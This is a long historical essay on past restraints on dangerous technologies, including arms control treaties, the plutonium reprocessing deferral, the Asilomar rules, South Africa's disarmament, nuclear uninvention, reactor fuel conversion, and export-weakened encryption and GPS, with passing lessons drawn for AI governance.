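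The rule on location later exposed a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. After six years of argument, they admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty, and they took it down. The Americans had no comparable evidence of what was going on inside Soviet biological laboratories.

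A protocol signed in 1974 limited each country to one missile defence site. The American site became fully operational in October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. With only 100 interceptors, it could not have coped with the number of warheads the Soviet Union would soon have.

The treaty was also meant to slow the competition in offensive weapons, but it was less successful at that. The number of Soviet and American long-range warheads rose steeply until the late 1980s, as both sides put more of them on each missile. Each side might well have deployed even more if the other had built a real missile defence, but nobody can measure how many more.

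President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, according to FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. Bush argued that the danger now came from terrorists and from hostile states with a few missiles, and that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against them. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile as an answer to American missile defences.

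However, Russia did not rush to build more warheads. Both arsenals shrank in the following years, probably because the new American system had only a few dozen interceptors, in Alaska and California. The theory predicts trouble when a defence becomes large enough to threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a national shield with interceptors in space, which the treaty would have banned. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

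### Leaving plutonium in the spent fuel

A nuclear reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. A large reactor discharges roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 200 kilograms of plutonium. That is enough for about 25 bombs, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb. While the plutonium stays in the fuel, it is hard to steal, because the fuel is heavy and so radioactive that an unshielded thief would soon receive a fatal dose. Reprocessing removes this protection by dissolving the fuel and chemically separating the plutonium, which people can then handle with fairly simple precautions.

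In the early 1970s the nuclear industry expected uranium to become scarce and reactors everywhere to have to run on recycled plutonium. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

President Gerald Ford announced in October 1976 that the United States would not go ahead with commercial reprocessing until there was good reason to think the world could overcome the risk of proliferation. He also asked other countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal support for a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

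Some in the industry replied that plutonium from power reactors made poor bombs. The US government then disclosed that it had successfully tested a bomb made from such material in 1962. Critics also argued that inspectors could safeguard a reprocessing plant well enough. But a plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium, and a 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Cameras and seals help, but inspectors cannot confirm from accounting alone that nothing is missing. They can much more easily confirm that a large commercial plant is closed than that a working one has lost nothing, although a small secret plant could escape notice either way.

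Carter hoped to set an example, but the countries that already had reprocessing plants mostly ignored it. France and Britain expanded theirs and took in fuel from foreign customers. The Soviet Union opened a new plant in 1977. Japan needed American consent to reprocess fuel that the United States had supplied, and Carter let it start its plant at Tokai after months of argument. These countries had less uranium, oil or gas than the United States, or had already spent a great deal on reprocessing, and they didn't see their own plutonium as a danger. West Germany planned a large plant but dropped it in 1989 after protests and rising costs.

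The United States had more success with countries that wanted their first reprocessing plant, but this success came from applying pressure. Early in 1976, South Korea cancelled its order for a French plant. That September, Taiwan promised to stop its reprocessing work. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants for the time being, and West Germany did the same in June 1977. West Germany kept to an existing deal with Brazil, but Brazil never built its reprocessing plant. France also withdrew from a contract with Pakistan in 1978. By then, Pakistan was pursuing a bomb by enriching uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

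The exporters agreed on common rules so that none of them would lose business by refusing a sale. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, had begun meeting in London in 1975, and the group had grown to fifteen by the time it published its guidelines in early 1978. Buyers had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, to physically protect the material, and to accept international inspection of what they bought. If a buyer copied an imported reprocessing plant, the copy would also be subject to inspection. Suppliers would "exercise restraint" in selling reprocessing and enrichment technology and would encourage buyers to share plants with other countries. The guidelines were voluntary and did not forbid any sale, but they dealt with foreign availability better than a ban by one country could have.

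Economics did more than policy to keep the American industry from reprocessing. President Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company opened a commercial plant because uranium was plentiful and fresh fuel was cheaper than recycled plutonium. Britain, which kept reprocessing until 2022, ended up with about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium and decided in 2025 to turn it into a form suitable for burial. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump ordered a new review of spent fuel recycling in May 2025.

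### A pause that ended in safer laboratories

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg didn't know, so he put off the experiment.

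In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins when they naturally lacked it. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter urged only caution about inserting other animal DNA. As far as anyone knows, the scientists it addressed complied. The field was small, most of its members knew one another, and they expected the pause to be short because the letter called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

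About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with a scale of precautions that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. The containment was partly physical, ranging from ordinary good laboratory practice at the lowest level to sealed cabinets behind airlocks at the highest.

The meeting also adopted biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weak that they would probably die if they escaped the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines requiring that no more than one in 100 million of these bacteria survive and keep the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. One approved strain needed nutrients not found in the human gut. A few experiments remained off limits, including work with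 genes from the most dangerous microbes.

This was a change from not building the technology to securing it. The change was reasonable because the worry was about accidents, which containment could directly reduce. Researchers could also test whether the worry was justified. In one experiment in the late 1970s, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Other work showed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed few special precautions.

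Enforcement relied mainly on money and reputation. The NIH could withdraw grants, but its rules did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved carrier DNA. A request like the 1974 letter would have been much harder to sustain once large profits were at stake.

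Critics have objected that the scientists at Asilomar judged the risks of their own work and left out most of the public. The organisers also set aside the deliberate use of recombinant DNA in weapons. Safeguards such as weakened bacteria could not stop a government that wanted to make dangerous ones, and Soviet weapons scientists were by then taking up the same techniques to do so. Containment is also unsuited to some accidents. Scientists who now oppose creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, fear that a single escape could be irreversible.

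## From 1987: dismantling missiles and nuclear programmes

Around 1970 the United States gave up germ weapons and missile defences that its commanders could do without. In December 1987 it agreed with the Soviet Union to destroy nuclear missiles that both countries had recently gone to great trouble to deploy.

The dispute over these missiles began with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO offered talks but also planned to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983. According to the US Department of Defense, the United States preferred a "zero option", under which neither country would have such missiles. The Soviet negotiators refused, then walked out in November 1983. They returned in 1985, and in July 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted the zero option worldwide.

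The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered conventional missiles too, because inspectors can't easily tell from the outside what kind of warhead a missile carries. By the June 1, 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, by NATO's count. The superpowers had never before agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. West Germany and four Eastern European countries unilaterally scrapped their own similar missiles between 1991 and 2002, without the treaty's inspections, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

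Crews burned the rocket motors, blew them up, or crushed and cut up the casings while inspectors from the other side watched. Each side could first remove and keep the nuclear device and the guidance system. The treaty therefore removed one way of delivering nuclear weapons without requiring either side to destroy a nuclear warhead.

Inspectors began by checking each side's declared list of missiles and bases. They later went back to make sure closed bases had stayed closed. Factories were harder to check because the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the plant for years and checked what came out of the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

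The total ban made inspectors' work simpler because any missile left after the deadline was a violation. In 1986 the two leaders had agreed in principle on a ceiling of 100 warheads each, which would have required inspectors who found an undeclared missile to work out whether it put the owner over the limit.

The right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and said American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew on August 2, 2019. Arms Control Today reported that on August 18 it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024.

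*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in how the two countries verified the INF Treaty or the later treaties on long-range weapons, START and New START, though some cheating may never have been discovered. The INF Treaty collapsed even though the United States had noticed a Russian violation. It complained for five years but never found a penalty that would make Russia stop. American officials also wanted missiles of the banned range to use against China, which had never joined the treaty. Both countries still had missile designers and factories, so they could start building the missiles again once they no longer wanted the ban.

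### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. By November 1989 it had six, and parts for a seventh. They used the simplest design, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, at least 20% of highly enriched uranium, and usually about 90% of the highly enriched uranium in a bomb.

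Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the programme for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), argues in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that South Africa's bombs never had much of a purpose. A South African colleague told him that those who built them "did it because they could". Kelley argues that a handful of bombs would have been of little use against Angolan and Cuban troops in open country, and that a safety defect held up production for most of the 1980s. By the time most of the bombs were ready, the war in Angola was ending.

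President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme dismantled on February 26, 1990. Technicians took the uranium out of the bombs, melted it down and returned it to the state corporation that had enriched it. They finished on September 6, 1991, ten days before South Africa's agreement to accept full international inspections took effect. The government declared the uranium but did not say what it had been for. Kelley reports that the bombs stayed in storage until 1993, intact except for the uranium, in case the government changed its mind. That March, de Klerk ordered staff to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on March 23, and the next day he told parliament that the bombs had existed.

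The inspectors therefore had to verify the dismantling of weapons they could no longer see. They started with the uranium. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount that goes in should equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount left in the waste. If some is missing, the owner may have hidden it. But small measuring errors matter, as they do at a reprocessing plant, because there is so much waste. If a plant has processed 300 tonnes of natural uranium, an error of 0.01 percentage points in measuring the uranium-235 content of the waste comes to about 30 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

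The first calculation for South Africa left a gap. The inspectors went through thousands of operating records, as well as technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the remaining gap was within the normal uncertainty, and that the plant's capacity was consistent with the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared.

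To check the bombs themselves, the inspectors compared assembly log books with handwritten dismantling lists, and matched the identification numbers on surviving parts. The South Africans had no records of taking apart the first device. They also had not recorded the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental models, because they considered it ordinary metal. Kelley's team found traces of highly enriched uranium on a piece of shrapnel at a test range where nobody expected to find any. The South Africans explained that workers had machined the part on the same lathes as the bomb cores.

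The inspectors counted a part as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognise its function, or if repairing it would take longer and cost more than making a new one. They applied a similar standard to two shafts dug for nuclear tests in the Kalahari desert. Engineers filled the shafts with sand and plugged them with reinforced concrete. This standard is sensible for hardware, but it would not work for an AI model because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone.

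Destroying the blueprints kept them from thieves but also destroyed evidence. Kelley's (2023) first lesson in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* is to destroy nothing until inspectors have had a chance to analyse it. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. By then the agency had lost most of its daily records of the 1993 visits, and a clerk had destroyed the few that turned up.

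South Africa was also unusually easy to inspect, because its government wanted to be believed. In Iraq, which obstructed inspectors in the early 1990s, the same job took hundreds of people and a large military-style operation. Even in South Africa, only the nuclear programme went through international verification, although the country also ended its chemical and biological weapons programmes, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*.

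### What happened to Ukraine and Libya

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its soil, more than Britain, France and China combined. It had physical custody of them, but Moscow kept the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and other help. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

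Libya had much less to give up. It had bought thousands of centrifuge parts from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It also had a set of bomb drawings, supposedly an unsolicited gift from Pakistan. In October 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, Britain and others intercepted a shipment of parts, and in December Muammar Gaddafi renounced the programme. The IAEA sent Kelley and one other weapons specialist to Libya, and they found no sign that anyone had tried to build a bomb from the drawings. The United States took away the centrifuge equipment, and Western governments lifted sanctions. In 2011 NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October.

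Many people have concluded that governments make themselves targets by giving up nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed a nuclear deterrent against Russia. In 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to attack. Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to give up the warheads, said in 2023 that he regretted doing so.

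The usual reply is that Ukraine had no working deterrent to give up. Its engineers might eventually have got past the codes, since Ukraine had built some of the missiles. But the warheads would have aged, and Ukraine had no plant for making new ones. It would also have faced hostility from both Russia and the United States while it was poor and badly needed Western aid. This argument strongly supports Ukraine's decision in 1994, but it applies less to a country that controls a finished arsenal and can maintain it.

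Kelley makes a similar point about Libya, which had a cache of documents and no means of using them. Nothing it surrendered in 2003 could have deterred NATO. Kelley describes the programme as failing, so Gaddafi might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had continued. When he gave the programme up, the United States had just invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, so the decision probably made him safer for several years.

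However, these replies don't change the fact that a country can't quickly get back warheads or centrifuges it has shipped out, while the governments that made promises in return can break those promises at any time. South Africa did not face this problem because its war was over and it was not relying on a foreign promise to keep it safe.

### Stopping short of a bomb

A government that doubts such promises may stop short of building a weapon but keep the means to do so. Ariel Levite called this "nuclear hedging" in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), and defined it as keeping a realistic option to acquire weapons within a few weeks to a few years. Japan, the standard example, has no known weapons programme, but it has tonnes of separated plutonium and engineers who could use it to build weapons.

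Levite compared nearly 20 countries that had set out to get nuclear weapons since 1945 and then turned back. Many turned back gradually, and some kept the option of building the weapons later. He argued that American pressure and protection played an important part, along with changes in each country's security and domestic politics.

Counts of these reversals vary and depend heavily on the definition of a programme. In a survey in Verfassungsblog, Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of them later abandoned. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so between 22 and 29 would have stopped. Including governments that only considered a bomb makes giving one up look easier than it is, because they had very little to dismantle.

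Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) combined case studies, including Iran and North Korea, with statistics on countries that had pursued nuclear weapons. Mehta found that countries were most likely to stop when the United States both offered rewards and threatened force. Libya fits this explanation well, but South Africa fits it rather badly. The effect of the rewards is also hard to measure, because American officials have most reason to offer them to governments that already seem willing to stop.

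Hedging is also dangerous, because neighbours cannot be sure a country will go no further. Iran enriched uranium to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, though Iran was not known to have built a bomb.

### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

Dismantling the weapons leaves behind the people who know how to make them. Kelley suspects that South African work on magnets for centrifuges may have helped Khan's network when the country's weapons engineers were looking for new jobs. The sociologists of science MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if such people retired and nobody replaced them, nuclear weapons would be, in a qualified sense, uninvented. The physics and the drawings would survive, but after a gap of perhaps two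 generations the tacit knowledge might be lost, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

MacKenzie reprinted the argument in *Knowing Machines*, along with its evidence, starting with Los Alamos. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by April 1943, and the physicist Eugene Wigner thought the rest would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on practical problems such as how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles.

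MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out important physics, and that a test within 25% of the predicted yield counted as pretty good. Designers therefore also relied on judgement, which newcomers learned by working alongside experienced colleagues. Newcomers took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write all of this knowledge down in a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. In the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 good designers, by one estimate.

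Their remaining evidence came from countries that had tried to copy the bomb. Even with Fuchs's description of the American bomb, Soviet scientists took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first Soviet reactor for making plutonium did not start up until June 1948, and even perfect bomb designers would have had to wait for plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that the first test by every later nuclear power seems to have worked, which is surprising if the necessary skills are hard to acquire.

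They conceded that later builders would know the task was possible, could borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional weapons, and might find a simpler route. Mackenzie and Spinardi accepted in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa had to some extent done.

An American experiment in the 1960s supports the same conclusion. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In about three years they produced a design for an implosion bomb, the more difficult type, that experts thought would work. Their task did not, however, include casting the explosives or machining the plutonium.

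The best evidence for the theory came later, from the United States itself. In the 2000s it set out to refurbish a submarine warhead and found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. Few records of the process remained, and almost everyone who had worked on it in the 1980s had left. When a new plant started production, the material came out wrong. Engineers eventually discovered that modern purification removed an impurity the old process had depended on, though the original workers had not known that it mattered.

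Fogbank delayed the refurbishment but did not stop it, and the United States still had weapons laboratories and old warheads to study. After a long gap without either, a country would probably lose much more of its ability to build compact hydrogen bombs than to build a simple uranium bomb like South Africa's, for which the main obstacle is getting enough highly enriched uranium.

### Changing the fuel in research reactors

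Many research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used to make bombs. The reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. Both superpowers exported such reactors during the Cold War, and some ended up in universities with little protection. Since 1978 an American programme has helped owners switch to low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235. A bomb made from low-enriched uranium would need several hundred kilograms or more, far more than most research reactors hold.

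The owner keeps the reactor and nearly all of its uses. The reactor needs at least as much uranium-235 as before, but a kilogram of uranium enriched to 19.75% contains much less of it than a kilogram enriched to 93%. Engineers must therefore fit about 4.7 times as much uranium into the same space. They developed denser fuels to do this, including one that suits most reactors and that American regulators approved in 1988. A converted reactor usually supplies slightly fewer neutrons, which is inconvenient for some experiments.

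By the mid-2020s the programme counted more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants that had converted or shut down. That total somewhat overstates what conversion has achieved, because some of the reactors that closed were old and would have closed anyway. Dozens of other reactors still use highly enriched uranium, many of them in Russia. Several of the most powerful ones in the United States and Europe cannot convert until an even denser fuel is ready.

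In 2024 Scott Kemp and four colleagues warned in *Science* that even uranium enriched to just below the 20% limit could make a practical bomb, given several hundred kilograms to a tonne of it. That matters more for planned power reactors, which would need that much fuel, than for a university reactor with a few kilograms.

Converting reactors also does not remove the highly enriched uranium already in storage, so the United States and Russia have taken back much of what they exported. South Africa converted its Safari-1 research reactor by 2009, but it had made its own uranium and did not have to return it. President Barack Obama asked the country to give up the uranium left from its bombs, and President Jacob Zuma refused.

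## The 1990s: deliberately weakened encryption and satellite navigation

Low-enriched fuel made research reactors safer to export and left them almost as useful. In the 1990s the United States tried something similar with encryption and satellite navigation, military technologies that civilians around the world now wanted. It kept the full version of each for itself and let others have a deliberately worse one. This policy was a middle course between selling a technology and refusing to sell it, and the United States later used it again for AI chips, with reduced-performance versions for China.

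The policy works best when honest customers and enemies need different things, as reactor operators and bomb-makers do. But as Diffie and Landau (2005) pointed out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all its users were armed forces, diplomats and spies, so the State Department controlled it as a munition. An exporter of munitions needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which a company selling software through shops could not do. Munitions law also did not require officials to consider whether similar products were available abroad, according to the Congressional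 Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

In the 1970s academics began publishing important work on encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted a legal power like the "born secret" rule for atomic data to control this research. It failed to get that power, but it could still influence what companies exported.

Export limits also weakened the encryption that Americans used. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive to make. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser, but the strong one was harder for Americans to get, and many settled for the weak one. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one. They worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood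 to gain from looser rules, and the government's motive is hard to prove. The effect itself is well supported. In 1996 a National Research Council panel that included many former officials concluded that the export rules were holding back strong encryption at home.

### What a 40-bit limit meant

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit cipher has 2^40 keys, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who knows no shortcut must try, on average, half of them to find the right one.

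By the late 1990s customers expected 128-bit keys. A 128-bit cipher has 2^88 (about 3.1 × 10^26) times as many possible keys as a 40-bit one.

In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Three years later two French students did it in a few days, using idle computers at their school. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated how long an attacker would need on average with specialised chips:

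| Attacker's equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---:|---:|
| $10,000 of off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | 18 months |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

At the same speed, the $10 million machine would take about 49 million billion years to find a 128-bit key. Yet encrypting with a 128-bit key usually took little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key.

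The 40-bit limit was not ideal for the NSA either. Its equipment had a fraction of a second to check whether an intercepted message was worth recording. If enough people had used even weak encryption, this check would have been much harder.

The rules also limited another kind of key. When a browser connects to a website, the two must first agree on a secret key that nobody else can learn. RSA, a widely used method for doing this, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Mathematicians know shortcuts for this problem, so RSA needs much longer keys than an ordinary cipher. "Export-grade" software typically used RSA numbers of 512 bits, about 155 decimal digits. Researchers first broke an RSA number of that size in 1999, after months of work on hundreds of computers. By 2015 anyone could do it in hours on rented computers for about $100, according to *A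 Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016).

### The retreat from the rules

The government first offered companies longer keys in exchange for access to them. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper system, which used 80-bit keys and left copies with federal agencies, but few people wanted it.

In November 1996 President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) prepared the transfer of control over commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department normally had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but the order exempted encryption from that requirement. It stated that exports could harm national security even if such products were available, and that the facts about them were too sensitive for courts to review. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to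 develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days. That September the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit exports, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit keys.

Customers could increasingly buy encryption products from foreign companies. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 products 18 months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong ciphers. One German company, Brokat, started by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software.

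An industry group that opposed the controls helped pay for the survey, which counted products rather than sales. A government study in 1996 had found that American software still dominated the world market and that some foreign products were weaker than labeled. But it also found that customers couldn't judge the strength of encryption and sometimes chose a foreign product for its label. American companies could therefore lose sales to foreign products that were no better.

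Officials could refuse an export licence even when similar products were available abroad, but lost sales gave companies a strong argument in Congress. By 1999, a bill to loosen the export controls had passed five House committees. A mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, had also persuaded an appeals court that the rules on publishing encryption code violated his freedom of speech. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. In September 1999 he announced that the government would loosen the controls.

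The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to most non-government customers outside seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. When the European Union lifted controls on exports among its members and close trading partners that June, the United States loosened its own rules again within weeks.

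Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, say the export controls on encryption failed. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls held back its spread for forty of their fifty years. The second view seems closer to the truth. The controls worked while few civilians wanted encryption and only a few companies made it, but stopped working once millions of people wanted it and programmers abroad could add it to free software.

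### Weak encryption in 2015

Export-grade encryption remained in software after the rules that led to it had ended. Engineers had built it into SSL and TLS, the protocols that secure web connections, alongside the full-strength version. After 2000, many programmers kept the weak modes so that their software would still work with older programs. This seemed harmless because an up-to-date browser would never request a weak mode.

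On March 3, 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. A browser and a website begin by negotiating which encryption to use. An attacker who controlled the network between them could change the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The website would then send a 512-bit RSA key, and because of a bug, many browsers accepted it even though they had not asked for it. An attacker who broke that key could read or alter the traffic between the browser and the website.

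Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. The figure fell to 6.5% a week later and 1.8% by March 2016, according to Adrian. American sites still listed as accepting it after the first week included those of the Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan, where the researchers worked. According to the discoverers' notice, reproduced by the security database Vulners, the NSA's website had also accepted the weak keys.

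FREAK also left an online election in Australia open to tampering. According to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), researchers announced the flaw less than two weeks before voting started, and a server that supplied visitor-tracking code to the voting site accepted export-grade keys. An attacker could have replaced that code to interfere with the ballot on a voter's screen.

In May 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, a similar attack on another way of agreeing on a key, called Diffie-Hellman. The flaw was in the TLS protocol, so it affected every modern browser. A website signed its part of the negotiation, but the signature did not show whether the site had chosen the strong or the weak mode, so an attacker could pass off a weak exchange as a normal one. Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4% were vulnerable, as were 14.8% of the mail servers the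 team scanned.

Breaking so many connections was practical because most of the websites had copied the same 512-bit prime number from popular server software. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) reported that a week of computing on that number made it possible to break individual connections in about a minute each.

These percentages measure how many servers were exposed, and nobody knows how often criminals or spies used either flaw. Browser makers fixed the problem fairly quickly by rejecting short keys. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the export rules before engineers drafted the protocol. That is probably right, but software makers also had 15 years to remove the weak modes. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of website encryption, still checks for them.

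### A deliberate error in GPS

The weakened version of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, was much easier to withdraw. A GPS receiver works out its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel at the speed of light, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the receiver's estimate of the distance to that satellite is wrong by about 30 metres.

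Under a policy called Selective Availability, the United States deliberately varied the timing of the civilian signal. Civilian users could rely on their receivers only to within about 100 metres, while American military receivers could remove the error with secret codes. During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, the United States had to switch Selective Availability off because it had too few military receivers and many of its troops were carrying civilian ones.

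Civilians also got around the error with a method called differential correction. A receiver at a precisely surveyed spot uses each satellite's signal to measure its distance from the satellite, then compares that with the true distance. It broadcasts the difference to nearby receivers, which have nearly the same error and can subtract it. With good equipment, the corrected position could be accurate to centimetres, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000). The US government, which was adding the error, also paid for the Coast Guard to broadcast corrections to ships.

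The users with the most money or skill could therefore avoid the weakened versions of both technologies. Surveyors bought correction equipment, and European banks bought Brokat's software. A capable enemy could have done much the same. The weakened versions mostly affected ordinary users, such as a hiker with a cheap receiver or an American who had downloaded the standard browser. Many browser users did not know their encryption was weak, while GPS users could check their readings against a map.

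On May 1, 2000, President Clinton announced that Selective Availability would end at midnight (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000). The Secretary of Defense had recommended the change. By then the armed forces could deny GPS to an enemy in one region, so they had less need to degrade the civilian signal worldwide. The commercial cost of doing so was also growing. In *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), the White House counted more than 4 million users and expected the $8 billion market to double in three years.

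Civilian accuracy improved overnight to within about 12 metres, and nobody had to buy a new receiver. The United States could remove the error for everyone at once because it owned the satellites that produced it. Nobody could switch off export-grade encryption in the same way, because it was in software on millions of computers, and each owner or manufacturer had to remove it separately.

The United States could still have turned the error back on. In September 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, says this decision removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users.

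By then the European Union was building its own system, Galileo. European transport ministers, who approved its development in March 2002, wanted a system under civilian control and work for European industry. Poor GPS accuracy cannot have been their main reason, because the United States had ended the deliberate error almost two years earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski emphasise the fear that Washington might deny GPS to others in a crisis, a fear that American promises could not fully remove. American officials lobbied against Galileo, partly because an enemy might use its signals in a war, but it began offering services in December 2016.

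## 1995 to 2026: banning weapons before they are used

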